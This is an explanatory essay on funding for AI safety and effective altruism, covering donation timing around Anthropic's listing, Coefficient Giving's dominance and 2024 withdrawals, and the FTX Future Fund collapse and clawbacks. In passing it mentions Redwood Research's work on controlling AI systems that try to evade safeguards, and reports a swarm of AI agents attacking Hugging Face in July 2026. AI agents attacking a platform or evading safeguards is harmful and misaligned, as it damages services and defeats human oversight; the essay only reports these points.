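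By contrast, governments and foundations already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on global health in poor countries, and even a few billion from AI employees would not come close to quadrupling that. Global health donors have other reasons to give quickly, including recent cuts in American and European aid.

### If the wave is late or small

Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, the listing could take a long time, and employees might prefer other causes. Another commenter was 95% sure that the AI industry was in a bubble. Events have so far supported Kaufman's view. A prediction market he cited put the most likely time for an IPO around June 2027. Anthropic listed seven months earlier, at about five times the $300 billion valuation he mentioned.

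But grants still can't be made until the lock-up ends and DAF holders recommend them. A donor who delayed her gift from December 2025 to December 2026 probably still gave ahead of most of the new money. Early money may remain scarce well into 2027, and longer if the accounts pay out slowly.

Uncertainty weakens the argument for giving sooner. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the field's budget quadruples and a 50% chance that it stays the same. A dollar held until later then does either a quarter as much good as a dollar given now or the same amount, for an average of about 0.63. Giving now is therefore 1.6 times as good, a smaller advantage than the 2.5-fold increase in the field's expected budget might suggest. Money held back works as insurance, because it is most useful if the new donations never arrive.

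### If the field grows along with the money

An extra dollar does less good when a field runs short of good projects. If the number of researchers and organisations grows as fast as the funding, the value of a dollar need not fall. If the budget quadrupled and the field's capacity doubled, a dollar given now would do only about twice as much good as one given later.

Nonprofits' capacity usually grows more slowly than their funding, because new research groups need experienced people to run them and those people take years to train. Early gifts can shorten the delay by paying for that training. For example, a grant that trains ten research managers in 2026 could help nonprofits make better use of $50 million in 2028. Limited capacity is therefore both an objection to early giving and a reason to fund training first.

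With these adjustments combined, giving now is about 1.6 times as good as waiting, a more realistic ratio than four. This assumes a 75% chance that the wave quadruples the budget while capacity grows by half, a 25% chance that it never arrives, and a 20% return on money held back in the meantime. The result is a good reason to bring forward gifts that a donor already planned to make, but a weaker reason to run down savings she might need. An error in any of the assumptions could easily erase the advantage.

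### How soon AI changes everything

Many people in this debate expect AI to transform society within a few years, but they disagree about what this implies about when to give. Research on preventing an AI disaster is worthless if it arrives afterwards, which favours giving now. Employees who share the expectation will probably also spend their donor-advised funds quickly. Giving would then rise more sharply, so money given before the rise would be scarcer and more useful.

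Donors also have reasons to save. As AI systems get better at research, a dollar may buy far more safety work in 2028 than in 2026, especially if charities can pay for AI labour instead of hiring people. Donors will also know more by then about which dangers are real. If a short period just before the most powerful systems arrive matters most, donors would want money ready for it.

But other people are likely to have money ready for a late emergency. In the middle case, DAFs would hold $49 billion from Anthropic's employees and the match, and at a payout of 12% a year, most of it would remain in 2030. A small donor who saves for such an emergency would add to a very large reserve, while a research group that needs to hire in the spring of 2027 still has few people to ask for money.

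## The Facebook fortune and a field with one main funder

Most philanthropic money for AI safety has come from the Facebook shares of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded the company, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through Coefficient Giving, which grew from a small project into the field's largest funder. In 2024 the couple stopped funding several kinds of work at short notice, and some groups had no obvious alternative funder.

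### From Good Ventures to Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz and Tuna started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. It worked closely with the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the two organizations' joint project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014. According to GiveWell (2017), the project became independent in June 2017. Good Ventures supplied the money, while Open Philanthropy's staff studied causes and recommended grants. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes them, for most of those years, as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

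The staff compared causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little other philanthropists spend on it, and how much a donor could achieve. This led them to farm animals, lead poisoning and, from 2015, AI safety. A large funder that looks for neglected fields will often become the main funder of those it enters. Before Open Philanthropy organised a fund to reduce lead exposure, philanthropists spent $10 million to $15 million a year on the problem, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The fund raised more than $125 million from a dozen partners.

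In November 2025 the organisation changed its name and opened its programmes to other donors, who can now pay into a fund for a cause or ask for a list of grants to make themselves. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, mostly for global health. The new model had therefore done least for AI safety, the field that relied most on Good Ventures.

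The couple intend to spend nearly all their wealth within their lifetimes. Transformer's comparisons imply that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion in March 2026, less than the average Anthropic founder's pledge, which is worth $16 billion at the offer price. If Good Ventures gives $1 billion a year, $10 billion would last about a decade without investment gains.

### How much it gives, and to what

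Published totals for Coefficient's giving differ by a factor of two. Its November 2025 press release reported more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving), and Transformer's article four months later implied about the same. A year after the name change, the Associated Press reported more than $8 billion. Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It has grown since, but paying out another $4 billion in one year would have required extremely fast growth. The higher figure probably includes promises that run over several years.

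The amounts below cover different periods, so they can't be added together.

| Cause | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of advanced AI | $324 million | 2025 |
| Other grants from its catastrophic-risk team | $85 million | 2025 |
| All global catastrophic risks, including AI | $1 billion planned | 2026 |
| Global health, through GiveWell | $1 billion committed | Announced July 2026 |
| Lead exposure, including partners' money | Over $125 million | Fund began in 2024 |
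| Economic growth and scientific progress, including partners' money | Over $120 million | Fund began in 2025 |

The best list of AI safety funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a small online grant platform. Its 2025 amounts total about $566 million, of which Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72%. Excluding the $85 million for other catastrophic-risk work lowers the share to 67%. The list counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and omits some of Coefficient's unpublished grants. No similar count seems to exist for effective altruism as a whole, though Moskovitz and Tuna are by far its largest donors.

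The listed funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with Coefficient's share falling to 54% or less. The OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, account for much of the rest. By a standard measure of concentration (one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares), the field had the equivalent of 1.8 equal funders in 2025 and would have 3.0 in 2026.

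These totals are far above the $110 million to $130 million often cited for 2024. Much of the difference must come from how AI safety funding is defined, because Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says climate change philanthropy was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. Under the broader definition, $1.5 billion a year from Anthropic's employees, the middle case in the earlier model, would not quite double the funding expected in 2026, which weakens the argument for giving before that money arrives.

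### The Anthropic stake

Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times, according to KSL. They have not named the nonprofit. The stake could now be very large, given how much Anthropic's shares had risen by the listing.

The transfer removes the couple's private gain, but the nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic prospers. Whether that matters depends on who controls the nonprofit and what it funds, which outsiders can't check because its name isn't public.

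Coefficient has been more open about its newer investments. In October 2026 it said that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, which has no stake in AI policy. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

### The withdrawal of 2024

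In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that received less than 5% of its yearly grants, and would take on no new causes for now. It said it had expanded too fast for its leaders to engage properly with everything it funded. It added that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

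Later figures imply that Good Ventures gave roughly $550 million in 2024, so the areas it left had probably received less than $28 million a year. That was a small share of its giving, but the foundation was the main source of income for some groups in those areas.

Good Ventures published no list of the areas it stopped funding. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, one participant named gene editing, wild animal welfare, research on whether AI systems could matter morally ("digital minds"), and the welfare of insects, shrimp and other invertebrates. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, was also cut off, according to its head, Oliver Habryka. He thought the policy was closer to a blacklist of certain people and methods than to a shorter list of priorities, because Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good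 Ventures still funded.

Moskovitz joined the discussion and answered critics for hours. He said money was no longer his scarcest resource, because every grant also used up attention, energy and political influence. Many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, although he had not voted for Boudin. The only link was a 2019 grant to a group that later backed Boudin, and the grant was for unrelated work. Moskovitz had thought about insects for a long time without becoming convinced, and wanted someone who cared more to take over. He wrote of the community around LessWrong, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore".

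It is hard to fault a donor for declining to fund work he doesn't believe in, but the decision did damage because there were so few other donors. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, called the reliance on one funder a structural risk and apologised to grantees for the surprise.

There seems to be no full account of who replaced the money. Longview set up a private fund for digital minds, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit whose interests include AI welfare, expects to give up to $100 million in 2026. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on animals in nature, survived. Its director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to depend too much on any one funder, and he now sees an outsize role for midsize donors.

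In October 2025 Good Ventures again became open to funding work on digital minds, and some work on conservative AI policy and the long-term future, case by case. In 2026 Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had financed until then. Moskovitz also funds Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that Habryka launched in July 2026. Part of the apparent diversification in funding is therefore Moskovitz's money, distributed according to other people's judgement.

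A group with six months of savings would have closed before Good Ventures changed its mind, while the gap in funding was only an inconvenience for a group that could operate for two years without a grant.

### What one large funder does well

Coefficient has 217 staff, of whom 43 work on its AI grantmaking teams. An Anthropic engineer with $20 million to give and a full-time job can't investigate charities nearly as thoroughly. But one organisation's staff can advise many donors, so a field can have the expertise of a large research team without depending on a single source of money.

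It is also hard to tell how good the experts are, because researchers can't count averted AI disasters as they can count deaths from malaria. A large staff may know a great deal about AI safety and still be wrong about which projects matter. Coefficient itself says, in an essay on its new model, that philanthropy has poor feedback because nothing forces money towards more effective uses.

A stronger argument is that a funder backed by a single fortune can be patient. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety seven years before ChatGPT, when few other foundations would have considered it. It helped start Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade their safeguards. After a swarm of AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside investigators, according to Semafor. A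 foundation that had to win over the public or raise its budget every year could hardly have waited a decade for that kind of result.

The events of 2024 cast doubt on whether a dominant funder will keep supporting unpopular work. Moskovitz was willing to support strange ideas while the portfolio was small. As it grew, people held him responsible for more grants, and he gave up some of the cheapest and strangest. If twenty donors had shared the responsibility, each would have had far fewer grants to defend.

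He had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker so that the grant decisions would no longer be his. His team replied that critics would blame him anyway. They were probably right, but an endowment would have protected the grantees, because they would have kept the money whatever people said about him.

Large funders also save charities a lot of time. Coefficient finds most of its AI grants through its own research, so many groups don't have to compete for them. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new programme housed at Manifund, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications. If each application took ten hours, applicants would have spent 5,810 hours in total, or 176 for each one funded. At $50 an hour, that work would be worth about $290,000, or 29% of the money awarded.

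But a single funder can waste applicants' time too. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy took six months to reject his plans for other programmes and never asked how much money he wanted. Shared application forms can reduce the extra work that having many funders creates. Lightcone Commons, for example, imports applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai.

A dominant funder can also keep money away from projects that would do harm. If three funders each have an independent 10% chance of approving a bad project by mistake, the chance that at least one approves it is 27%, compared with 10% with a single funder. One participant in the forum discussion similarly argued that a field with many donors is less able to stop grants that embarrass everyone.

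### When one judgement counts everywhere

The same arithmetic favours having several funders when the project is good. A sole funder that recognises 70% of good projects leaves the other 30% with nothing. Three independent funders with the same skill would all miss a good project less than 3% of the time. Having many donors therefore makes both good and harmful work more likely to get funded. Finding good work matters more for most research, where a failed project only wastes money, but a single funder's power to block a project may matter more for a public campaign that could discredit the whole field.

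Coefficient has admitted mistakes that other funders could have caught. It says it was slow to see that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a smaller multi-donor fund, was already paying for some of it. Staff also identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but then waited, partly for more data. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre for research on philanthropy, that she wished they had moved faster, since lead does irreversible harm to children's brains.

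Coefficient also says it can usually offer outside donors AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures would fund. The figure deserves some caution because Coefficient has an interest in attracting donors and relies on its own estimates. If it is even roughly right, the field's main funder has been leaving out grants that are much better than some it makes, because its owners don't want to fund them or because the recipients need another source of funding.

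A dominant funder can also influence people it doesn't fund. A participant in the 2024 discussion knew people who had copied Open Philanthropy's division between causes when deciding on their own spending or careers. That division partly reflected the private opinions of two donors. People who copied it because they thought it came from neutral research would have made the field less varied.

Applicants may also drop topics they suspect their main funder dislikes, so the funder never learns that they wanted to study them. Habryka said that most of the discouragement he felt came from casual conversations with staff and people close to them. He had lost funding and was hardly neutral, but Moskovitz accepted that his own decisions had had "a chilling effect", which he said he had not intended. Nobody seems to have measured how common such self-censorship is.

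Smaller funders can cause the same worry. In October 2026 SFF publicly withdrew a recommended grant after finding a researcher's public statements objectionable. An applicant who loses a grant this way can turn to another funder, if that funder doesn't share the first one's view of her.

Many policy groups now try to get less than half of their budget from any single funder. If a group follows that rule and has raised $400,000 elsewhere, it can accept up to $400,000 from Good Ventures. If a new donor gives $100,000, the group can accept another $100,000 from Good Ventures. This gives small donors unusual power, but if the new donor leaves, the group may have to turn down $100,000 that Good Ventures is still willing to give.

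Longer notice would solve part of the problem more cheaply. A funder that supplies most of an area's money could promise two years of shrinking grants before it leaves. In the areas Good Ventures left, two years of grants would have cost at most about $56 million, even if the grants hadn't shrunk. Every group would have had time to find other donors, when dozens were suddenly competing for the same few.

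### Private power over public questions

Some critics would object even if Coefficient always chose well. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, argues that large philanthropy is a form of private power over public matters. A foundation has no voters who can remove its directors and no customers to lose, and the people who know its work best often want its money. The public also subsidises philanthropy through the tax system. In the earlier Californian example, a $1 million gift of shares cost the donor $146,000, and the federal and state governments gave up the other $854,000.

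Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, goes further in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022). She argues that citizens should be able to deal with one another as equals, and that a gift can put some of them under the donor's authority even when it benefits them. Coefficient estimates that its global health grants have saved more than 100,000 lives. That is an excellent reason to make the grants, but it does not answer her objection about who had the right to decide.

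Reich also gives the best defence of such foundations, which is that a foundation that answers to neither voters nor shareholders can pay for slow, risky experiments that politicians and companies avoid. If an experiment works, the public can adopt it through democratic government, and if it fails, the government has not had to run it. On this view, the foundation's lack of accountability is useful as long as someone accountable decides whether to adopt the experiment more widely.

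Much of Coefficient's technical work fits this defence well. It paid for Cybench, a set of tests for whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, which government institutes now use to examine models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute has taken up the kind of research Redwood pioneered. In both cases, officials could examine the work and decide it was no good.

The defence is weaker for policy work. Coefficient has also funded think tanks that advise governments on AI, and training programmes whose graduates now work in government. If one donor pays for the research, the people who recommend it and the training of the people who judge it, the government's decision is not a very independent test of that research. Each grant may be sensible on its own, and without them governments might have had to rely on AI companies for most of their expertise, which would be worse for democracy.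 But the argument for having several funders is much stronger in policy work than in laboratory research.

Reich also defends philanthropy because it adds variety, since donors can support causes that a majority of voters would never fund. Coefficient adds variety to society as a whole by funding work on caged hens or AI disasters, but it reduces variety within AI safety, where people with minority views need the main donor's approval.

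Donors can partly meet Saunders-Hastings' objection by giving up control. Moskovitz said in 2024 that he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board, and outside evaluators now recommend the grants made with his money in SFF. But he also wrote, "I do want agency over our grants". Most donors feel the same way, so a field can't count on them to give up control.

### Several hundred donors with the same advisers

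Anthropic's employees could end the field's dependence on a single fortune, but several hundred donors would not necessarily make several hundred separate judgements. They share an employer and often friends, and most of their wealth is in the same stock, a danger that the collapse of the FTX Future Fund made plain. A standard formula for correlated choices gives a rough idea of how much variety they would add. If *n* donors give equal amounts, and *r* is the correlation between any two donors' choices, together they are worth about

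*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent donors. When *r* is 0, each decides alone. When it is 1, they all do the same thing.

| Correlation between any two donors | Independent donors that 300 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 |

Even slight agreement among donors removes most of the variety in their judgements. At a correlation of 0.1, raising the number of donors from 300 to 1,000 barely increases the number of independent judgements, while halving the correlation nearly doubles it. Nobody knows the correlation for Anthropic's staff, and outsiders can't estimate it because donor-advised funds disclose too little about individual grants.

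Advisers could push it up. New donors are busy and will get many requests from charities, so many will want someone to screen those requests. Shorb said his relationships with philanthropic advisers might matter more than the few Anthropic employees he had met. Coefficient advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and may refer them to Longview or AISTOF for a ready-made fund. Both make their own decisions, but Coefficient gave Longview some of its early funding, and people in this small field often move between the same organisations, so a donor who consults two advisers may get similar opinions from both.

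Still, donors can reject their advisers' advice. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore research on digital minds, Good Ventures declined, and there was no other large donor to ask. With 300 donors, the same staff could take the proposal to people who liked it. Even if 200 of the donors followed their advisers on everything, a group that every adviser had rejected could approach the other 100. Shared advisers would bring back the risk that one mistaken judgement spreads across the field, but no single couple could end an area's funding by losing interest.

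Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed about whether donors could be independent inside Coefficient. Moskovitz thought he had power because there were no other funders, and that it would shrink as others joined. Habryka expected the staff to keep protecting Good Ventures' reputation when they advised other donors. He thought that if a new donor arrived with more than about $200 million, some of the staff should leave and set up a separate organisation. Moskovitz's view is more plausible for a donor who could easily take her money elsewhere, while Habryka's applies better to someone giving $300,000 a year, whom an adviser can risk disappointing.

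Some new funders are less tied to this circle. The Astralis Foundation draws on well over a dozen donors in several countries, supports work in Europe and Asia, and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Transformer had named it as a likely beneficiary of giving by Anthropic staff, but that rule would prevent it from accepting their money. In Germany, the investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years. These sums are small compared with Coefficient's, but a few million dollars from a donor with different contacts may add more variety than another $100 million given through the usual advisers.

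Anthropic's donors could get much of the same benefit by setting aside part of their money for groups their own adviser had turned down. If 300 donors each had $1 million a year to give and reserved a tenth, such groups could compete for $30 million, slightly more than Good Ventures probably withdrew in 2024.

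## The FTX Future Fund and the risk of counting on one source of wealth

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a charitable fund that planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By mid-November FTX was bankrupt and the fund's staff had resigned. Lawyers for FTX's creditors later asked charities to return money that many had already spent.

### From launch to collapse

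FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist who said he had gone into finance to earn money to give away. The FTX Foundation's Future Fund supported work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. In its launch announcement, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the fund said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion that year and particularly wanted projects that could grow to use tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Spending even $100 million would put it at a similar level to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, according to *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022).

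By June the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million.

| Method | Grants | Amount | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the fund's staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| Chosen by outside "regrantors" | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |

The fund explained in *Announcing the Future Fund’s Regranting Program* (2022) that it used regrantors because big donors often don't know about the best opportunities. It gave more than 100 people budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked their proposals for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and usually decided within 72 hours. One law student got an answer within 24 hours, in time to turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity policy.

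The open call was less successful. Over 1,700 people applied within three weeks, and the fund accepted 4% of them. It had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the field, but most of the applications it liked came from people already in that field or in effective altruism.

After a few months, the fund judged that its regrantors were doing well, although more than half had not yet made a grant. It closed before anyone could do the fuller review it had planned. Having more than 100 people choose grants gave recipients no financial protection, because all the money came from FTX.

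In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not repay them because it had let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, use the money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In a letter quoted in The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*, they wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded their grants. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that they also expected to leave many promised grants unpaid. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud, according to Fortune (2024).

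### Returning money already received

Grantees who had received their money then faced clawbacks, which are demands to return payments that a bankrupt company made before it failed. Under American bankruptcy law, an estate can recover money that the company moved to defraud its creditors, or gave away while insolvent without getting fair value in return. Even an honest charity usually has a weaker defence than a supplier that sold FTX computers at a normal price, because the charity gave FTX nothing in exchange.

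| Grantee | Received from FTX | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, UK and US | $26.8 million in 2022 | $26.8 million |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million | About half |
| GiveWell, through another charity | $1.5 million | $625,000 |

Effective Ventures, which then housed several of the movement's main organisations, said in *EV updates* that it had repaid everything it received from FTX in 2022. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, said in its post on the settlement that it had also returned all its FTX funds. GiveWell had passed its grant on to its recommended charities in May 2022. It agreed to repay half, less costs, and used its own unrestricted money so that those charities would not face claims.

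Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had spent nearly all of its grant by the time FTX failed. After a settlement of about $2 million and legal fees equal to 15% of what it had received, it was left with roughly $1.4 million for $4 million of work. Jaan Tallinn and a related fund provided $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance to be recovered by halving Lightcone's future grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightcone also lost its support from Good Ventures, and its annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million.

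FTX had made over 1,200 charitable donations, according to a court-appointed examiner quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post. By 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. It started with the largest gifts and concluded that pursuing the smallest would cost more than it recovered. Disputes with other grantees lasted longer. In October 2023 the estate asked a court to let it demand records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that had received $6.5 million, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*.

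The two-year deadline for lawsuits passed in November 2024, as *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained. Grantees could still be at risk if they had agreed to extend the deadline, and possibly if they lived abroad. A New Zealand recipient thought he might have to wait six years to be certain. After the deadline passed, another recipient gave his whole grant to charities for the global poor.

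### FTX's stake in Anthropic

FTX repaid its customers partly with money from its stake in Anthropic. It invested $500 million in the company in 2021, 25 times what the Future Fund had granted for AI by June 2022. In early 2024 the stake was about 7.8% of Anthropic, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

The FTX estate sold about two-thirds of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, according to Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). It sold the remaining 15 million shares at $30 each, for $452 million, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. The sales raised about $1.34 billion in total, 19 times what the estate had collected from charities.

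The two sales covered about 44.5 million shares. If each share has since been split into ten, as the split-adjusted prices paid by later investors suggest, they would have been worth about $37 billion at Anthropic's IPO price. But the estate had to raise cash for creditors, and in 2024 it could not have known how far the shares would rise.

Most customers were due to receive about 118% of their claims, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). The court valued those claims at November 2022 prices, so customers missed most of the later rise in cryptocurrencies. Their recovery also depended a good deal on investments that happened to do well. When the estate began asking charities for money, nobody could assume that customers would be repaid in full.

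### Easy money before the collapse

Effective altruists were worried about the new wealth well before FTX failed. In spring 2022, effective altruist employers were raising salaries and spending more freely on travel, retreats and student organisers, though there seem to be no good figures for the increase. FTX encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Lightcone bought a hotel property in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it, without direct funding from FTX. The venue later earned more than expected and was close to covering its costs, so some of the expansion proved useful.

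In a forum post preserved by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, one writer feared that money was replacing sincere newcomers with "resume padders". The writer had heard of chat groups devoted to gaming grant applications, and pointed to the Atlas Fellowship, which offered students $50,000 scholarships with no strings attached and had received $5 million from the Future Fund. Another popular post from those months was titled "I feel anxious that there is all this money around". William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism and an unpaid adviser to the fund, also wrote about how extra funding could do harm.

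Most of this worry concerned waste, appearances and bad incentives. Some people had considered that FTX might fail, but they worried mainly about losing future donations, and few seem to have planned for having to return past ones. Axios' *Effective altruism* (August 2022) described Bankman-Fried's $135 million purchase of naming rights to a sports arena, which he hoped would bring FTX more profit to give away. Such publicity made FTX look rich, but grantees could not learn from it whether customers' deposits were safe.

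### Inquiries, reforms and unanswered questions

The most detailed public inquiry examined Effective Ventures' British charity. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's money after FTX collapsed, but that its governance had been weaker before then. One trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another advised the Future Fund, so it was sometimes unclear whom they were acting for. The charity had not required new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022. It had also failed to follow or regularly review its financial procedures as its income grew. The commission found no evidence that the trustees had mishandled a conflict over FTX's money. The two trustees with FTX roles resigned during the inquiry.

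Effective Ventures separately hired the law firm Mintz, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures began reforms soon after FTX's collapse and continued them during the investigation, tightening its checks on donors and expanding its legal staff. After the investigation, it announced that it would turn its projects into independent organisations. They included 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups. The separation limits the damage if another donor fails, because a claim against one organisation is less likely to reach money meant for another.

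Critics wanted a wider inquiry. Charlotte Alter reported in Time in 2023 that former colleagues had warned the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before FTX failed. Leaders could have ignored those warnings without knowing that he was stealing, so Mintz's finding does not settle whether they did. Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of crime was not the only concern, but it withheld details of the investigation to protect confidentiality and legal privilege. No comparable public inquiry has covered the whole movement.

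In January 2023, about ten members of the movement published a broader critique, *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, most of which they had written before the crash. Among other things, they objected to how few people controlled the movement's money and decisions. Breaking up Effective Ventures partly addressed this, but the new organisations still depended largely on the same funders.

### How Anthropic's money differs

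Bankman-Fried gave away money that FTX owed to its customers, whereas Anthropic's employees are giving shares they earned as pay. Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned equity. That is right in ordinary cases, but there could be exceptions if a donor was already insolvent when she gave, perhaps because she had borrowed heavily against her shares. Even then, only her own gifts would be affected.

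The company's match is also fairly safe from clawback. American courts have generally held that a company that issues new shares of its own gives up nothing its creditors could have claimed. Anthropic's cash gifts would be more exposed, as FTX's were, if the company were insolvent when it made them.

Having many donors also makes a charity's income easier to predict. If a charity has one donor, who has a 10% chance of stopping each year, it has a 10% chance of losing all its donations that year. If it has 300 equal donors who each have the same chance of stopping, but decide independently, it will almost always lose between 5% and 15%. The average loss is the same, but the charity with 300 donors can plan for it. Many donors offer this protection only against events that affect them separately, such as a divorce or a change of heart. A fall in Anthropic's shares would affect all of them at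 once.

How exposed a charity is also depends on how far the gift has progressed.

| Where the money is | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Shares an employee has promised | She changes her mind, or the price falls |
| Shares in a donor-advised fund | The price falls, or she delays the grant |
| Cash or mixed investments in the fund | She delays the grant or chooses another charity |
| Cash the charity has received | The charity spends it badly |

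Charities that received FTX money could owe it back even after spending it. By contrast, a gift from Anthropic wealth generally becomes safer at each stage, so a charity has good reason to ask donors to sell the shares and pay the grant early.

Finding other donors helps less if they own similar assets. In November 2022 about 85% of effective altruist funding came from two sources tied to two or three volatile assets, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a forum post. Today a general fall in AI shares would hurt both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors. Tallinn, another important funder of AI safety, was an early investor in Anthropic. Moskovitz's Facebook fortune offers more protection, but technology stocks often fall together.

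Anthropic's donors could also damage charities' reputations, even if the donors lost no money. Bankman-Fried's conviction hurt effective altruism's credibility far beyond the groups he funded, as Dagens PS notes. A scandal at Anthropic could similarly hurt charities closely associated with it, even if they didn't have to return any donations.

### A charity whose donors' stock halves

A hypothetical charity has a $5 million budget, of which holders of one company's stock give $3 million (60%) and other donors give $2 million. The stock then loses half its value. The charity has $2.5 million in reserve and keeps spending at the same rate.

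| What the stockholders do | Their gifts | Total income | Reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give from funds that had already sold the stock | $3.0 million | $5.0 million | Not needed |
| Give the same number of shares | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | 20 months |
| Give a third fewer shares | $1.0 million | $3.0 million | 15 months |
| Stop giving, as FTX did | $0 | $2.0 million | 10 months |

If the charity had kept its reserve in the same stock, the reserve would halve too, and each of these periods would be half as long. Its board should therefore sell donated shares soon after receiving them, even if it expects the price to rise.

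A rule against relying too heavily on one stock can leave a charity with less money, even after the stock crashes. If the charity had limited stockholders to 20% of its income, it could have accepted only $500,000 from them, for a budget of $2.5 million. After the crash, it would have $2.25 million. The dependent charity would still receive $3.5 million if its donors gave the same number of shares.

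The charity does better by taking the money and spending it slowly. If it spent $4 million and saved $1 million each year, it would have $2 million in cash after two years. With income of $3.5 million after the crash, it could then keep all its programmes running for another four years. Some donors may object to their gifts going unspent, and an AI safety group that expects a crisis soon may reasonably choose to spend faster. Such a group should hire on fixed terms or fund projects that can end when the money runs out.

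### Anschell's advice for a richer movement

Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient, published his own advice in February 2026. He expected money to become easier to find and capable people scarcer, so he urged people to work directly on important problems, and especially to start organisations or pilot projects that could later use large sums well. He thought earning money to donate would become relatively less valuable.

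He made a partial exception for politics. American law limits how much each person may give to a candidate, so one rich donor cannot replace many smaller ones. Anthropic also matches gifts only to tax-deductible charities. Advocacy groups organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may lobby much more freely but don't qualify, so ordinary donors might do more good by supporting them.

Anschell also wanted organisations to spend more on legal compliance, conflict-of-interest policies and checking prospective staff for past harassment or misconduct. One group's bad behaviour could damage the reputation they all share, and newly rich donors would bring more press attention. He suggested asking how an action would look in the New York Times.

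His advice on governance matches the Charity Commission's finding that Effective Ventures had grown faster than its controls. These safeguards are also cheap. A charity whose annual budget grows from $5 million to $20 million could spend $400,000 a year, or 2% of the larger budget, on a finance director, a lawyer and outside auditors.

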